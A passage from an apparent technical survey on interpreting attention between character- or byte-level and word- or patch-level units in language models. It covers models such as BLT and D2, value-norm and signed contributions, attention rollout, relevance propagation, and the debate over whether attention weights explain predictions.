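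Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns by itself which characters belong to which subwords. Their evidence is that supplying this alignment explicitly, as extra position information, did not clearly help. On noisy social-media texts, where the task was to find names, it lowered the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 57.80 to between 56.23 and 57.06. On news text, the best variant raised it from 91.81 to 92.15. These results fit their suggestion, but they would also fit a model that did not need the alignment, for instance because it used the characters for general information about the sentence. The subword-to-character maps could help distinguish these explanations, since a model that had learned the alignment might be expected to place much of each subword's weight on its own letters.

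The exchange also helped the character model far more than the subword model. On the social-media texts, the character model alone had an F1 score of 24.27, which rose to as much as 42.42 when it could attend to subwords. The subword model's score rose only from 56.38 to 57.97. For finding a cross-level link that a model depends on, attention from characters to subwords looks like the better place to start, provided the prediction comes from the character model.

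### Gates and guided attention

Some models join words and characters with weights that look like attention but don't range over positions in the text. In 2016 Rei, Crichton and Pyysalo used a gate of this kind in a network that labels each word of a sentence, for example as part of a name. The network has two vectors for every word: x, which it looks up in a word list, and m, which it builds from the word's characters. It mixes them entry by entry:

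x̃ = z · x + (1 − z) · m

The network computes the gate z from x and m, with one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the vectors. The shares of the two sources sum to 1, as in attention, but here both sources describe the same word. If z is close to 0 in most entries, the mixed vector came mainly from the spelling, which would be sensible for a rare word. The gate can't show which letters mattered, or whether any other word did. Reducing z to one number per word also requires averaging over its entries, which may hide that some entries of the mixed vector came from the word list and others from the spelling.

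Attention-via-attention, a mechanism from machine translation, uses the weights over source words to guide the weights over their characters. In a simple version, a character's final weight is its word's weight multiplied by the character's share within the word. A letter with a 0.9 share of a word weighted 0.1 has a final weight of 0.09, while a letter with a 0.2 share of a word weighted 0.7 has a final weight of 0.14. The second letter looks more important only because its word has more weight. A reader who sees only the final character weights can't tell how much of each comes from the word's weight and how much from the letter's share within the word.

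The decoder in Chen and colleagues' translation system connects the word and character weights more loosely. For each word it produces, the decoder first attends to the source words and uses the result to update its state. The updated state is then the query for a second attention over all the source characters. The word weights can influence the character weights only through this state, so a character may have a large weight even if its word had a small one. Unlike the encoder, the decoder normalizes the weights of all the characters in a single softmax, so readers can directly compare characters from different words on a map. Adding this decoder to the character-aware encoder raised the average BLEU score for English-to-Chinese translation from 23.39 to 24.99.

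### What current byte-level models use

Several newer byte-level models have dropped cross-level attention in one or both directions. Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues (2026), in *Scratchpad Patching*, a paper from May 2026, tried it on the way into the patches and on the way back to the bytes. It noticeably improved predictions on the way in, but brought no measurable benefit on the way back. They therefore kept the first link and replaced the second with addition:

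u_n = z̃_{ℓ−1} + x_n, if byte n is not the last byte of patch ℓ

u_n = z̃_ℓ + x_n, if it is the last

Here x_n is the byte's own vector, z̃_ℓ is the large transformer's output for patch ℓ, and u_n goes to the decoder. The bytes have access to the same patches as in BLT, but there are no attention weights to read.

Pagnoni and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about BLT, that cross-level attention was most effective in the decoder. They compared versions with 1 billion parameters by bits per byte, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. Without cross-level attention, the error on a sample of the training data was 0.866. Attention in the last encoder layer and the first decoder layer reduced the error to 0.861, and extending the attention to all decoder layers reduced it to 0.846. Extending the attention to all encoder layers as well reduced the error only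 to 0.844.

The two findings come from different architectures, and Zheng and colleagues give no figures for their comparison, so it's hard to say which is more general. But the gain in BLT may have little to do with the attention weights. A BLT byte can attend only to pieces of one patch vector, while each additional attention layer supplies that vector again and adds learned parameters. If the gain comes from supplying the vector repeatedly, decoder attention could help a lot even if its weights mean almost nothing.

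*Scratchpad Patching* can also give a single patch several rows in the map into the patches. Its main purpose is to reduce the delay described earlier, in which most bytes of a patch have to rely on the previous patch's vector. Where the next byte is hard to predict, the model creates a temporary patch vector, or scratchpad, from the bytes of the patch it has read so far. Each scratchpad has its own attention weights, so an eight-byte patch with scratchpads after its third and sixth bytes has three rows of weights, over three, six and eight bytes. The last row determines the patch vector that later patches can use, while the first two affect only predictions inside the patch. For fixed eight-byte patches, scratchpads reduced the error from 0.6691 to 0.6345 bits per byte, slightly below the 0.6366 of a model that ran every layer on every byte.

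H-Net and Bolmo, two other patch-based models from 2025, have no cross-level attention map. H-Net learns where to place patch boundaries with a small network called a router. It then represents each patch by the vector of a single byte, and adds the processed patch vectors back to the bytes. A researcher can inspect the router's scores, but these show where the patch boundaries fall, not what either level took from the other. Bolmo is a version of Olmo 3, a subword model with 7 billion parameters, converted to work on bytes. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes Bolmo as a model that pools bytes into patches and uses recurrent networks for its byte-level encoder and decoder.

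Even where cross-level attention exists, it may not be the part of the network that handles spelling. In Edman and Fraser's experiments, the word-level layers run on a subset of the byte positions, chosen by the spaces between words, and add their results back at those positions. Spelling information therefore has to reach the word positions through byte-level attention in other layers. Among their 12-layer models, the pure byte model averaged 62.6% on the CUTE spelling tasks, while a model with ten word-level layers between two byte-level layers averaged 0.1%. Restoring byte-level attention in the ten middle layers, with everything else in them still at the word level, raised the average to the 44.0% mentioned earlier.

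The ten-layer model handled general language almost as well as the pure byte model, averaging 39.8% on three benchmarks compared with 41.2%. Its collapse on CUTE was partly a matter of scale, because a 24-layer model with 18 word-level layers in the middle averaged 59.0%, though that was still well below the pure byte model of the same size. Alternating the 18 word-level layers with byte-level ones, instead of grouping them together, raised the average to 68.1%. All these models are small and trained on English, but BLT and Bolmo have the arrangement that did badly here, with a single byte-level layer before a long run of coarse ones. A map of attention between levels may therefore leave out much of the attention that matters for spelling, which operates among the bytes themselves.

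A network without a separate coarse level may also develop something like one. In *Byte Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on bytes with no patches. They asked a 1-billion-parameter model to copy strings of English words written without spaces, and mapped the attention from each copied byte to the original string. In the middle layers, the attention was concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and several consecutive copied bytes attended to the same position. These positions seem to hold summaries of the text just before them. If so, a large weight on the last letter of a word may mean that the model used the whole word. A researcher who expected a pure byte-to-byte map would then mistake a coarse link for a fine one.

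To test whether the model could work from such summaries, Wang and colleagues grouped the bytes into spans averaging about four bytes and replaced the vectors in each span with their mean in a chosen run of layers. When they did this in the last 7 of the 28 layers, the model performed about as well as before on several tasks, without retraining. The same change made a subword model perform much worse. The result supports the idea that the later layers can work with local summaries. It doesn't confirm that the positions in the attention maps are those summaries, because a separate byte model chose the spans and the test averaged every position in them. The maps also cover only part of the network, since three quarters of its layers use a recurrent mechanism with no softmax weights.

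Much larger models without a coarse level now exist. In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues converted Qwen3.8, a subword model with 27 billion parameters, to process one byte at a time without patches. Its CUTE score rose from 75.2% to 84.0%, but it generated Chinese text at about a quarter of the original speed. The converted model has no cross-level attention, so researchers looking for word-level units would have to search its byte positions.

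### The arrangements compared

The table lists the links between levels discussed here and includes D2 for comparison. Where a link has no attention weights over text, the last column shows what a reader can learn from the link instead.

| Example | Direction (query → key) | What each query can reach | Question the weights answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, encoder | Word → characters | Characters inside the word and those outside it, in separate softmaxes | Which characters within each group did this word draw on? |
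| Chen and colleagues, decoder | Translated word → source characters | All characters in the source sentence | Which source characters did this translated word draw on? |
| Cosma and colleagues | Token → characters | Characters of this token and earlier ones | Did this token draw on its own spelling or on earlier text? |
| BLT encoder | Patch → bytes | Bytes of the same patch | Which bytes inside this patch had the most weight? |
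| *Scratchpad Patching*, into patches | Patch or scratchpad → bytes | Bytes of the same patch read so far | Which of these bytes had the most weight at this point? |
| BLT decoder | Byte → pieces of a patch vector | One patch, usually the previous one | None about the text, since the pieces match no part of it |
| D2 | Letter → words | Every other word in the window | Which other words did this letter draw on? |
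| Entanglement model, subword side | Subword → characters | All characters in the sentence | Which characters did this subword draw on? |
| Entanglement model, character side | Character → subwords | All subwords in the sentence | Which subwords did this character draw on? |
| Gate of Rei, Crichton and Pyysalo | None | Two vectors for the same word | Did this word's vector come from the word list or the spelling? |
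| Attention-via-attention | Translated text → source characters, guided by word weights | Characters of the source words | Which characters had the most weight, given the weights of their words? |
| H-Net and Bolmo | None | No choice between positions | None; boundary scores show only where patches begin and end |
| Byte transformer of Wang and colleagues | Byte → bytes | This byte and earlier ones | Which earlier positions did this byte draw on, including any that summarise a word? |

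## Turning attention weights into contributions

An attention map from D2 can show that most of the attention weight for the last letter of a noun falls on the preposition before it. People usually also want to claim that the preposition made the model favour a particular case ending. Supporting that claim requires the preposition's contribution, which is the positive or negative amount by which it changed the prediction. Calculating the contribution from an attention weight takes some multiplication and several decisions about what to add up.

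### From a weight to a signed contribution

In an invented example, the final letter of a word attends to three context words with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The first word would stand out on a heatmap.

The network multiplies each weight by the word's transformed value,

f(x) = W^O W^V x

where x is the word's contextual vector, and W^V and W^O are the learned value and output matrices. If α_j is the weight of word j, the attention output is the sum of the products α_j f(x_j). The output matrix is easy to forget, but D2 performed worse when AlKhamissi and colleagues tried to remove it. Suppose the three transformed values have lengths of 0.5, 3.0 and 1.0. The weighted vectors then have lengths of 0.333, 0.734 and 0.090, so the second word now ranks above the first.

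A length is never negative, so it can't show which answer a word supported. For that, the researcher picks two candidate diacritics, say damma and kasra, and looks at the gap between their logits, the scores that the classifier's softmax turns into probabilities. A positive gap favours damma. D2 passes the attention output directly to its classifier. If the classifier is a single linear layer, the gap is a plain sum, and word j adds

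c_j = α_j (u · f(x_j))

where u is the difference between the classifier's weights for damma and for kasra on the attention output. The part in brackets is the word's effect per unit of weight, or how far it would move the gap if it had all the weight. With effects of 0.2, −1.0 and 0.5, the contributions are 0.133, −0.245 and 0.045.

| Context word | Score | Weight | Length of transformed value | Weighted length | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution to the gap |
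|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.665 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.245 | 3.0 | 0.734 | −1.0 | −0.245 |
| Third | 0.0 | 0.090 | 1.0 | 0.090 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

The second word has the largest effect, although its weight is little more than a third of the first word's. It counts against the answer that the first word supports. Together the three words move the gap by −0.067, slightly towards kasra.

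These contributions apply only to the choice between damma and kasra. With 15 labels, the same word might favour damma over kasra but fatha over damma, so a researcher has to specify the pair. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach to English verbs, explaining the difference between the logits of two verb forms.

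A contribution also differs from the effect of deleting the word. If the second word were deleted and nothing else changed, the softmax would divide its weight between the other two, giving them 0.881 and 0.119. The attention would then move the gap by 0.236 instead of −0.067, a change of 0.303 rather than 0.245. For D3, even the simple sum fails because its nonlinear decoder lies between the attention and the classifier.

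### How much value lengths vary in practice

The second word overtook the first only because its value was more than 2.7 times as long. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured how much such lengths vary in BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads each, using 992 text sequences from Wikipedia. Their norm-based analysis ranks items by the length, or norm, of the weighted vector αf(x) instead of by the weight α.

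Within a head, the standard deviation of the value lengths averaged 22% of their mean. Variation of that size can change how words with similar weights rank by contribution, but it would rarely reverse the ranking of two words with weights of 0.665 and 0.245. In the most variable head, though, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

A large attention weight is most misleading on a separator or punctuation mark. BERT's separator tokens, which mark where a passage ends, often have very large weights. For them, the rank correlation between weight and value length was −0.69, so the largest weights tended to go with the shortest values, and these tokens contributed little to the attention output. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

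Common words also had shorter values. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its value and only 0.06 with its weight. This matters for Arabic case endings because prepositions are among the most common Arabic words, and in one of D2's two successful maps the largest weight is on a preposition. If D2 scales its values as BERT does, that preposition contributed less than its weight suggests. Anyone with the trained model could check this by computing αf(x) for the same sentence.

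A long vector can point in a direction that the classifier ignores, and two long vectors can cancel each other. The signed contribution is therefore more informative than length where the path to the logits is linear. Length is the better measure when later layers make the signed contribution hard to calculate.

### Combining heads, letters, layers and windows

D2's attention formula describes a single head, but most transformers have several heads in each layer, and the order of operations matters when combining them. Suppose two heads each give a word a weight of 0.5, and the second head's vector exactly cancels the first's. The word's net effect is zero, but averaging the weights gives 0.5, and adding the lengths of the two vectors makes the word look even more important. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add a word's weighted vectors over all heads before measuring the length of the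 sum. Signed contributions can be added directly, since positive and negative amounts cancel.

The same rule works when a word's letters supply the keys and values. A researcher with a word-to-character map can add up the weighted value vectors of each word's letters to get one vector per word. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl, 2025) does this with word pieces in order to compare two language models that split the same word differently.

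In D2 each letter of a word has its own row of weights. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl use the query of a word's last piece to represent the whole word, because that piece predicts what comes next. But D2 predicts a label for every letter, so the row to read is the one for the letter whose diacritic needs explaining. In "his book", that is not the last letter. Averaging the rows can obscure a large weight in that letter's row. If the letter with the case ending gives a preposition 0.8 of its weight and the other four letters give it 0.1 each, the average is only 0.24.

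Layers are harder to combine. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) warns against adding up the attention to one position over several layers, because the vector there may hold a different mixture of words in each layer. D2 has only one attention layer, but a BLT decoder can have several.

D2 chooses its final label by a vote over overlapping 20-word windows, so a letter in the middle of a long sentence has ten attention maps, one per window. A researcher can calculate the contributions in each window for the same two diacritics, and separate the windows that voted for the winning label from the rest. Averaging over all ten can mislead because the vote ignores margins. D2 may score damma slightly above kasra in six windows and kasra far above damma in the other four. Damma would then win the vote, but the averaged contributions would support kasra.

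Distance from the letter's own word can also distort a context word's measured contribution. A context word eight places away shares only six of the ten windows with the letter's word, and a word 18 places away shares only one. Counting a missing word as zero makes distant words look weak because they share fewer windows, regardless of what the model learned. Dividing by the number of shared windows avoids this, but the figure for the most distant words then depends on a single window.

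### Vectors that resemble one another

The calculation so far credits each contribution to a position in the sentence, but the vector at that position also contains information about neighbouring words. In recurrent networks, the vectors at different positions can become very similar.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this similarity in LSTM networks with attention, which they trained on 12 datasets for tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state h_i and the mean h̄ of all m states:

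conicity = (1/m) Σ cos(h_i, h̄)

The alignment measure equals 1 when all the vectors point the same way. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 for the trained networks, but was as low as 0.02 for random vectors on two medical datasets. If the vectors all lie in a narrow cone, any weighted average of them lies in the same cone, so very different weights can lead to nearly the same output.

These networks also gave disproportionate attention to punctuation, which made up 11.0% of the tokens in Yelp reviews but received 28.6% of the attention. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that each hidden state may summarise the whole context instead of the word at its position. If so, a large weight on a full stop doesn't mean the model relied on the full stop. D2's word vectors also come from an LSTM, although a two-layer bidirectional one, so their conicity would be worth measuring before interpreting D2's maps.

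Signed contributions can be corrected by subtracting the average effect per unit of weight. This is useful because the weights sum to 1, so whatever the values have in common reaches the output in full, however the weight is divided among the words. In the invented example, the average is −0.1. Subtracting it leaves effects of 0.3, −0.9 and 0.6, and multiplying these by the weights gives 0.200, −0.220 and 0.054. The sum, 0.033, is how far the learned weights moved the gap compared with equal weights for all three words. When the vectors are nearly identical, the corrected contributions shrink towards zero, while the uncorrected ones may stay large.

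In transformers, attention mixes information from different words. Brunner and colleagues tracked this mixing in BERT using gradients, which measure how sensitive one quantity is to small changes in another. For each hidden vector, they computed the length of its gradient with respect to every input token, then divided by the total to get shares. After the first layer, the input token at a position typically accounted for 30.6% of the hidden vector at that position. This share fell to 14.4% by the sixth layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share in 30% of cases.

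Yet a learned linear map, followed by a search for the nearest input vector in the same sentence, identified 93% of the original tokens from the last layer. A vector can therefore be recognisable as the one for "cabinet" even when other words contributed most to it. The search shows that information about the word is still present, but not that the attention used it. Most of the mixing was local, so if an attention map highlights a word, the information probably came from that word or one close to it. But for case endings, an explanation that is off by even one word can be wrong.

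### More keys than dimensions

Different sets of weights can also produce exactly the same output. Suppose each value is a single number, and three keys have the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an average of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Nothing later in the network could distinguish the two cases. Multiplying the weights by the values doesn't solve the problem, since the contributions are 0, 0.5 and 0.5 in the first case and 0, 0.2 and 0.8 in the second.

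Brunner and colleagues proved that with n keys and value vectors of d entries, there are at least n − d − 1 independent ways to shift weight between keys without changing the output or the total weight. Each head in BERT has 64 dimensions, so inputs of 66 or more tokens are guaranteed to have alternative weights that produce the same output.

This is one advantage of attention over words. A letter in D2 attends to at most 19 other words, and each value vector probably has far more entries than that, since the word encoder has 256 hidden units. By contrast, a window of 20 words with 13 letters each holds 260 characters, and a 64-dimensional head attending to all of them would have at least 195 independent ways to shift the weights without changing its output. But few keys guarantee unique weights only if no value vector is a combination of the others, and LSTM states that resemble one another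 may come close to violating that condition.

Brunner and colleagues compute what they call effective attention by subtracting the component of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the example with three keys, both sets of weights reduce to 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which still gives an output of 1. Effective attention can be negative and no longer has to sum to 1, so it is awkward to show as a heatmap. In BERT, it matched the raw weights exactly for short inputs and diverged from them as inputs grew longer. It also lacked the raw weights' peak on separator tokens in the middle layers, which agrees with the norm-based result.

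### Weight on spaces and bytes

In character models, large weights often fall on characters that mean nothing by themselves. Golub and He (2016), in *Character-Level Question Answering with Attention*, built a network that read a question character by character and turned it into a database query. In the examples they plotted, attention typically peaked at the spaces. The encoder ran from left to right, so it had just read a complete word when it reached a space, and they concluded that its state there probably summarised the preceding characters. Attention for the name of a person or thing spread over more of the word than attention for the relation in the question, perhaps because a few letters are often enough to recognise a name.

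Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2020), in *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation*, counted the source characters that had the highest attention weight at some step in a system that translates Finnish into English one character at a time. Separators, the symbols between words, made up 31.4% of these characters. When the model was producing an ordinary character, its highest weight still fell on a source separator 29.6% of the time.

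BERT's separators also have large weights but contribute little. Tang and colleagues argue that theirs are different. Their system has only one attention layer with one head, so if the attention collected nothing, the decoder would have no new information about the Finnish sentence. Simple classifiers also identified grammatical features of a word much better when their input included the separator's vector. This is a good argument for the separators in general, but it may not hold at every step, since a decoder halfway through an obvious English word may need nothing from the source. Measuring the length of αf(x) at the separators would help test this, because it should be small if the attention is collecting nothing and large if the separators carry information about words.

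They then trained a model from scratch that could attend only to separators. It scored 16.0 BLEU, compared with 17.2 for the unrestricted model. Separators can evidently hold most of the information needed for translation, at least when the model is trained to rely on them. In the unrestricted model, the information was more spread out. A classifier that used only a word's last vector, which belongs to the separator, identified the word's grammatical case 57.9% of the time, while one that ran all the word's vectors in order through an untrained LSTM with random weights reached 92.3%.

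To get word-level contributions from such a model, a researcher could add each separator's contribution to that of the preceding word. This makes sense for a left-to-right encoder like Golub and He's. It is riskier for the Finnish system because its encoder includes a bidirectional layer, so the separator's vector also contains information about the next word.

BLT mixes neighbouring bytes even before its first attention layer. Pagnoni and colleagues add six vectors to each byte's embedding, one for each sequence of three to eight bytes ending at that byte. For the final *n* in "George R.R. Martin", the longest sequence covers the surname plus the space and full stop before it. BLT's encoder layers then let every byte attend to a window of up to 512 preceding bytes, which can extend into earlier patches. When a patch gives a large weight to that *n*, the model may be using the surname, the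 full name or the sentence before it. The attention map can't distinguish these possibilities, and multiplying the weight by the value vector doesn't help, because that vector contains the same mixture.

### The bypass path in D2

The analysis above covers only information that passes through the attention. In D2, sentence context also reaches the classifier along the bypass path, through the letter's own vector g. If the classifier is linear, the gap between two diacritics' scores has one part from g and another from the attention.

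Suppose that in the invented example g and the classifier's constant terms add 1.5 to the gap. The total is then 1.433, and the model chooses damma over kasra whatever the three context words contribute through the attention. If g and the constant terms added only 0.05, the heatmap would look the same, but the contribution through the attention would make the model choose kasra. A heatmap should therefore come with both totals, one for the attention and one for g and the constant terms. The context words may also have influenced g. The second word contributes −0.245 through the attention, but it might add 0.9 through g and so support damma overall.

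AlKhamissi and colleagues tested how much the attention adds to D2's accuracy by training versions of D2 without it. They did this both with and without sentence dropout, which randomly blanks words during training. The last column of the table is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Version | WER | WER ignoring last letters | Words wrong only in the last letter |
|---|---|---|---|
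| D2 | 5.53% | 3.27% | 2.26% |
| Without attention | 5.80% | 3.44% | 2.36% |
| Without sentence dropout | 5.71% | 3.36% | 2.35% |
| Without either | 5.78% | 3.45% | 2.33% |

With sentence dropout, removing the attention raised the error rate by 0.27 percentage points, or roughly 340 of the 125,000 words in the test set. Without sentence dropout, the increase was 0.07 points, or roughly 90 words. AlKhamissi and colleagues give one figure for each version and no range over repeated training runs, so the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

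The last column is more surprising. They examined the attention maps for case endings, where other words should matter most, but most of the gain came from other errors. With sentence dropout, attention reduced the share of words wrong only in the last letter by 0.10 points and the share with other errors by 0.17. Without sentence dropout, attention made last-letter errors very slightly more common. These differences are too small to prove much, but they don't support the idea that the attention module mainly finds grammatical parents.

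The results show that a network of this design can reach nearly the same accuracy without cross-level attention, but not how much the trained D2 relies on it. Each version was trained from scratch, so the one without the module could learn to send the same information through the word vectors, while the full D2 may depend heavily on the attention for certain letters. An average over the whole test set could also hide a small group of sentences where the attention matters a great deal. The full model's extra parameters might account for part of the gain, whatever the attention weights are. To find out what the trained model uses, a researcher has to change something inside it and leave the rest alone.

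### Attention rollout and attention flow

Some methods try to deal with mixing by following attention back through every layer. The best known come from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. A transformer layer adds the attention output to the vector already at each position, through a residual connection. Attention rollout assumes that the two count equally, and represents each layer as

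A = 0.5 W_att + 0.5 I

where W_att is the layer's attention map averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for each position keeping its own vector. Multiplying these matrices from the top layer down to the bottom gives a single map from output positions to input tokens.

In the invented example, suppose an earlier layer has already mixed the three words. The vector at the first position is now 60% first word, 30% second and 10% third. The vector at the second position is 40%, 50% and 10%, and the one at the third is 10%, 30% and 60%. Multiplying the letter's weights by these shares and adding up the results for each word turns 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 into 0.506, 0.349 and 0.145. The first word's lead over the second shrinks because part of the vector at the first position came from the second word.

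Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe, and calculates the largest amount that could flow from an output position to each input token. A path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 counts as 0.2 in rollout, which multiplies them, and as 0.4 in flow, which takes the smaller weight. The computation required for flow grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout. Flow is therefore a poor choice for characters, since a sequence 13 times as long takes more than 28,000 times as much computation.

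Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" symbol, ranked the tokens by how much the prediction changed, and compared that ranking with each method's scores. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. This is a large improvement, but the model was small and the task simple. For DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model classifying sentiment, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and all three correlations were low, at 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. They also warn that in left-to-right models both methods are biased towards the earliest tokens, because more positions can attend to them.

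Rollout corrects for only one of these problems. It leaves out the value vectors, output matrices and feed-forward layers, and its equal split between the residual connection and the attention is an assumption. Its scores are also the same for every label, so they can't show that a word pushed the prediction towards damma rather than kasra.

Rollout scores for different positions also become more alike with depth. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, explain this with the theory of products of stochastic matrices, whose rows each sum to 1. Suppose two positions each attend equally to themselves and to the other. After the residual adjustment, the rows are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). After six such layers, they are about (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), so both positions have nearly the same explanation. In transformers that predicted people's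 age from blood chemistry and other measurements, Biccari and colleagues found that rows grew more alike with depth. They note that this pattern alone is not evidence that the network has learned anything, and they use rollout only to describe how attention spreads, not to explain predictions.

Rollout suits two-level models poorly. In D2, LSTMs mix information below the attention, and they have no attention maps to multiply. In BLT, a researcher could multiply the maps from bytes to patches, between patches, and back to bytes. The result would miss the pooling that initializes each patch vector and the vectors for byte sequences, both of which carry information that bypasses the attention.

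### Relevance propagation and its present standing

Newer methods start from the prediction and divide its logit, or the gap between two logits, among the parts of the network that produced it. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a unit's share is called its relevance, and the unit passes it back to its inputs in proportion to what each supplied. If two inputs supplied 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The relevance in every layer should add up to the same logit, apart from what constant terms absorb. The inputs can include residual connections and feed-forward layers, so the method can cover paths that bypass attention as well as attention itself.

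Nonlinear steps need special rules, and the three methods that Arras and colleagues compare use different ones. Standard LRP for transformers treats the attention weights as constants, so in the invented example it would pass the full −0.245 back to the second word's value. AttnLRP passes half to the value and half to the weight, and then passes the weight's half to the query and keys. It can therefore credit words for influencing where the attention went, although its rule for the softmax does not preserve the total. ALTI-Logit also holds the weights constant, and it does not trace the output of feed-forward layers back to the input. Because these rules are choices, a contribution from any of the three methods is exact only under that method's assumptions.

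*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics behind such scores, says that rollout and relevance propagation have both become standard for transformers. Researchers still use rollout, but often as a baseline for new methods to beat. In *AtMan* (2023), for example, rollout had an average precision of 23.1 at finding the relevant text in a question-answering test, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. The comparison was somewhat unfair to rollout, because its designers had tested it only on encoders, not on models that generate text. Arras and colleagues did not test rollout because earlier work had found it inferior to methods that decompose the logit.

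The ranking of the newer methods is less settled. *Tracing the Evidence* (September 2026) lists AttnLRP alongside a method that combines attention with value vectors and second derivatives, and another that follows routes through the network's internal components. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (March 2026) reported the highest faithfulness on three datasets with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ahead of raw attention, rollout and several gradient methods. Most of these rankings come from the developers of the winning method, and the tests differ, so the rankings are a weak basis for choosing a method. The evidence against raw attention is more consistent. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) changed the input while holding the attention maps fixed, and still found that some words with large weights had little effect on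 the output.

Relevance propagation has a practical advantage over rollout for D2 because it also has rules for recurrent networks. One could trace relevance from the gap between damma and kasra back through the attention and g, then through both LSTMs to the original word vectors. This would give each word one signed score that includes the bypass path. The score would still depend on the rules for the LSTM's gates, so one would need to check it against what the model does when the word changes.

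## Testing a map by changing the attention weights

Suppose D2 gives a preposition most of the attention weight for a noun's case ending. If the ending depends on that weight, moving the weight to another word should change the prediction. A researcher can test this without changing the sentence by running the network as usual up to the attention, replacing the weights by hand, and letting the rest of the network compute its output from the same value vectors. Only the weights differ between the two runs, so any change in the output comes from them.

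Several groups published tests of this kind in 2019, mostly on text classifiers, and disagreed about what the results meant. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits their work with moving researchers from looking at attention maps to intervening in the network.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained bidirectional LSTMs with one attention layer to classify texts, answer questions and decide whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that attention weights that explain predictions should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with the gradient of the output with respect to each word and with the change in the output when they deleted the word.

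The rankings of words by attention, gradients and deletion were compared using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Depending on the dataset and class, the average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and deletion 0.05 to 0.44. The gradient and deletion rankings generally agreed with each other more than either did with attention.

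Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and their more or less random ranking could lower τ. Jain and Wallace conceded this, but they had also trained models with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. With that encoder, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, although the texts had just as many irrelevant words. The low scores therefore probably come from the LSTM, which mixes information from different words before the attention step. Even Jain and Wallace's main critics found this part of the paper convincing (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019, *Attention is not not Explanation*). The result is a bad sign for D2, whose word vectors also come from a bidirectional LSTM.

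### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then altered the weights directly. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and measured how far the output moved, using the total variation distance between the old probabilities p and the new ones q:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

If 0.05 of probability moves from one label to another, the distance is 0.05. For many texts the median change was small, even when one word had held a large share of the attention weight.

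Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the learned ones but barely change the output. They allowed the output to change by a total variation distance of at most 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between the two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the divergence was close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the learned weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", but the model's score was 0.01 both times. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the score, so highlighting either one is misleading.

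Different weights can produce the same output. In the previous section's invented example, weights of 0, 0.378 and 0.622 move the gap between damma and kasra by −0.067, the same change the learned weights produce, even though the word that dominated the heatmap has no weight.

The one clear exception was a model that detected diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. Shuffling its weights changed its positive predictions a lot, and adversarial weights were hard to find. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words that indicate diabetes very reliably. A preposition that determines the case of the next noun is a similarly decisive cue, so D2's weights may matter for some letters even if they don't matter for most.

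Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the network would never produce these adversarial weights. Its attention module computes weights from the vectors, using parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed the module and searched for weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so they could adjust 179 numbers to match a single output score.

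To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial models, which had to compute their weights with one set of parameters for all texts. The training loss was

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where ŷ_a and α_a are the adversary's predictions and attention weights, ŷ_b and α_b are those of the original model, KL is another measure of how much two sets of weights differ, and λ sets how much that difference counts. On four datasets, the adversaries reached an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51 while their predictions differed from the original's by an average TVD of only 0.014 to 0.036. Their accuracy was about the same. For a given difference in weights, though, the predictions changed more than in the text-by-text search, so Jain and Wallace had overstated how freely the weights can vary.

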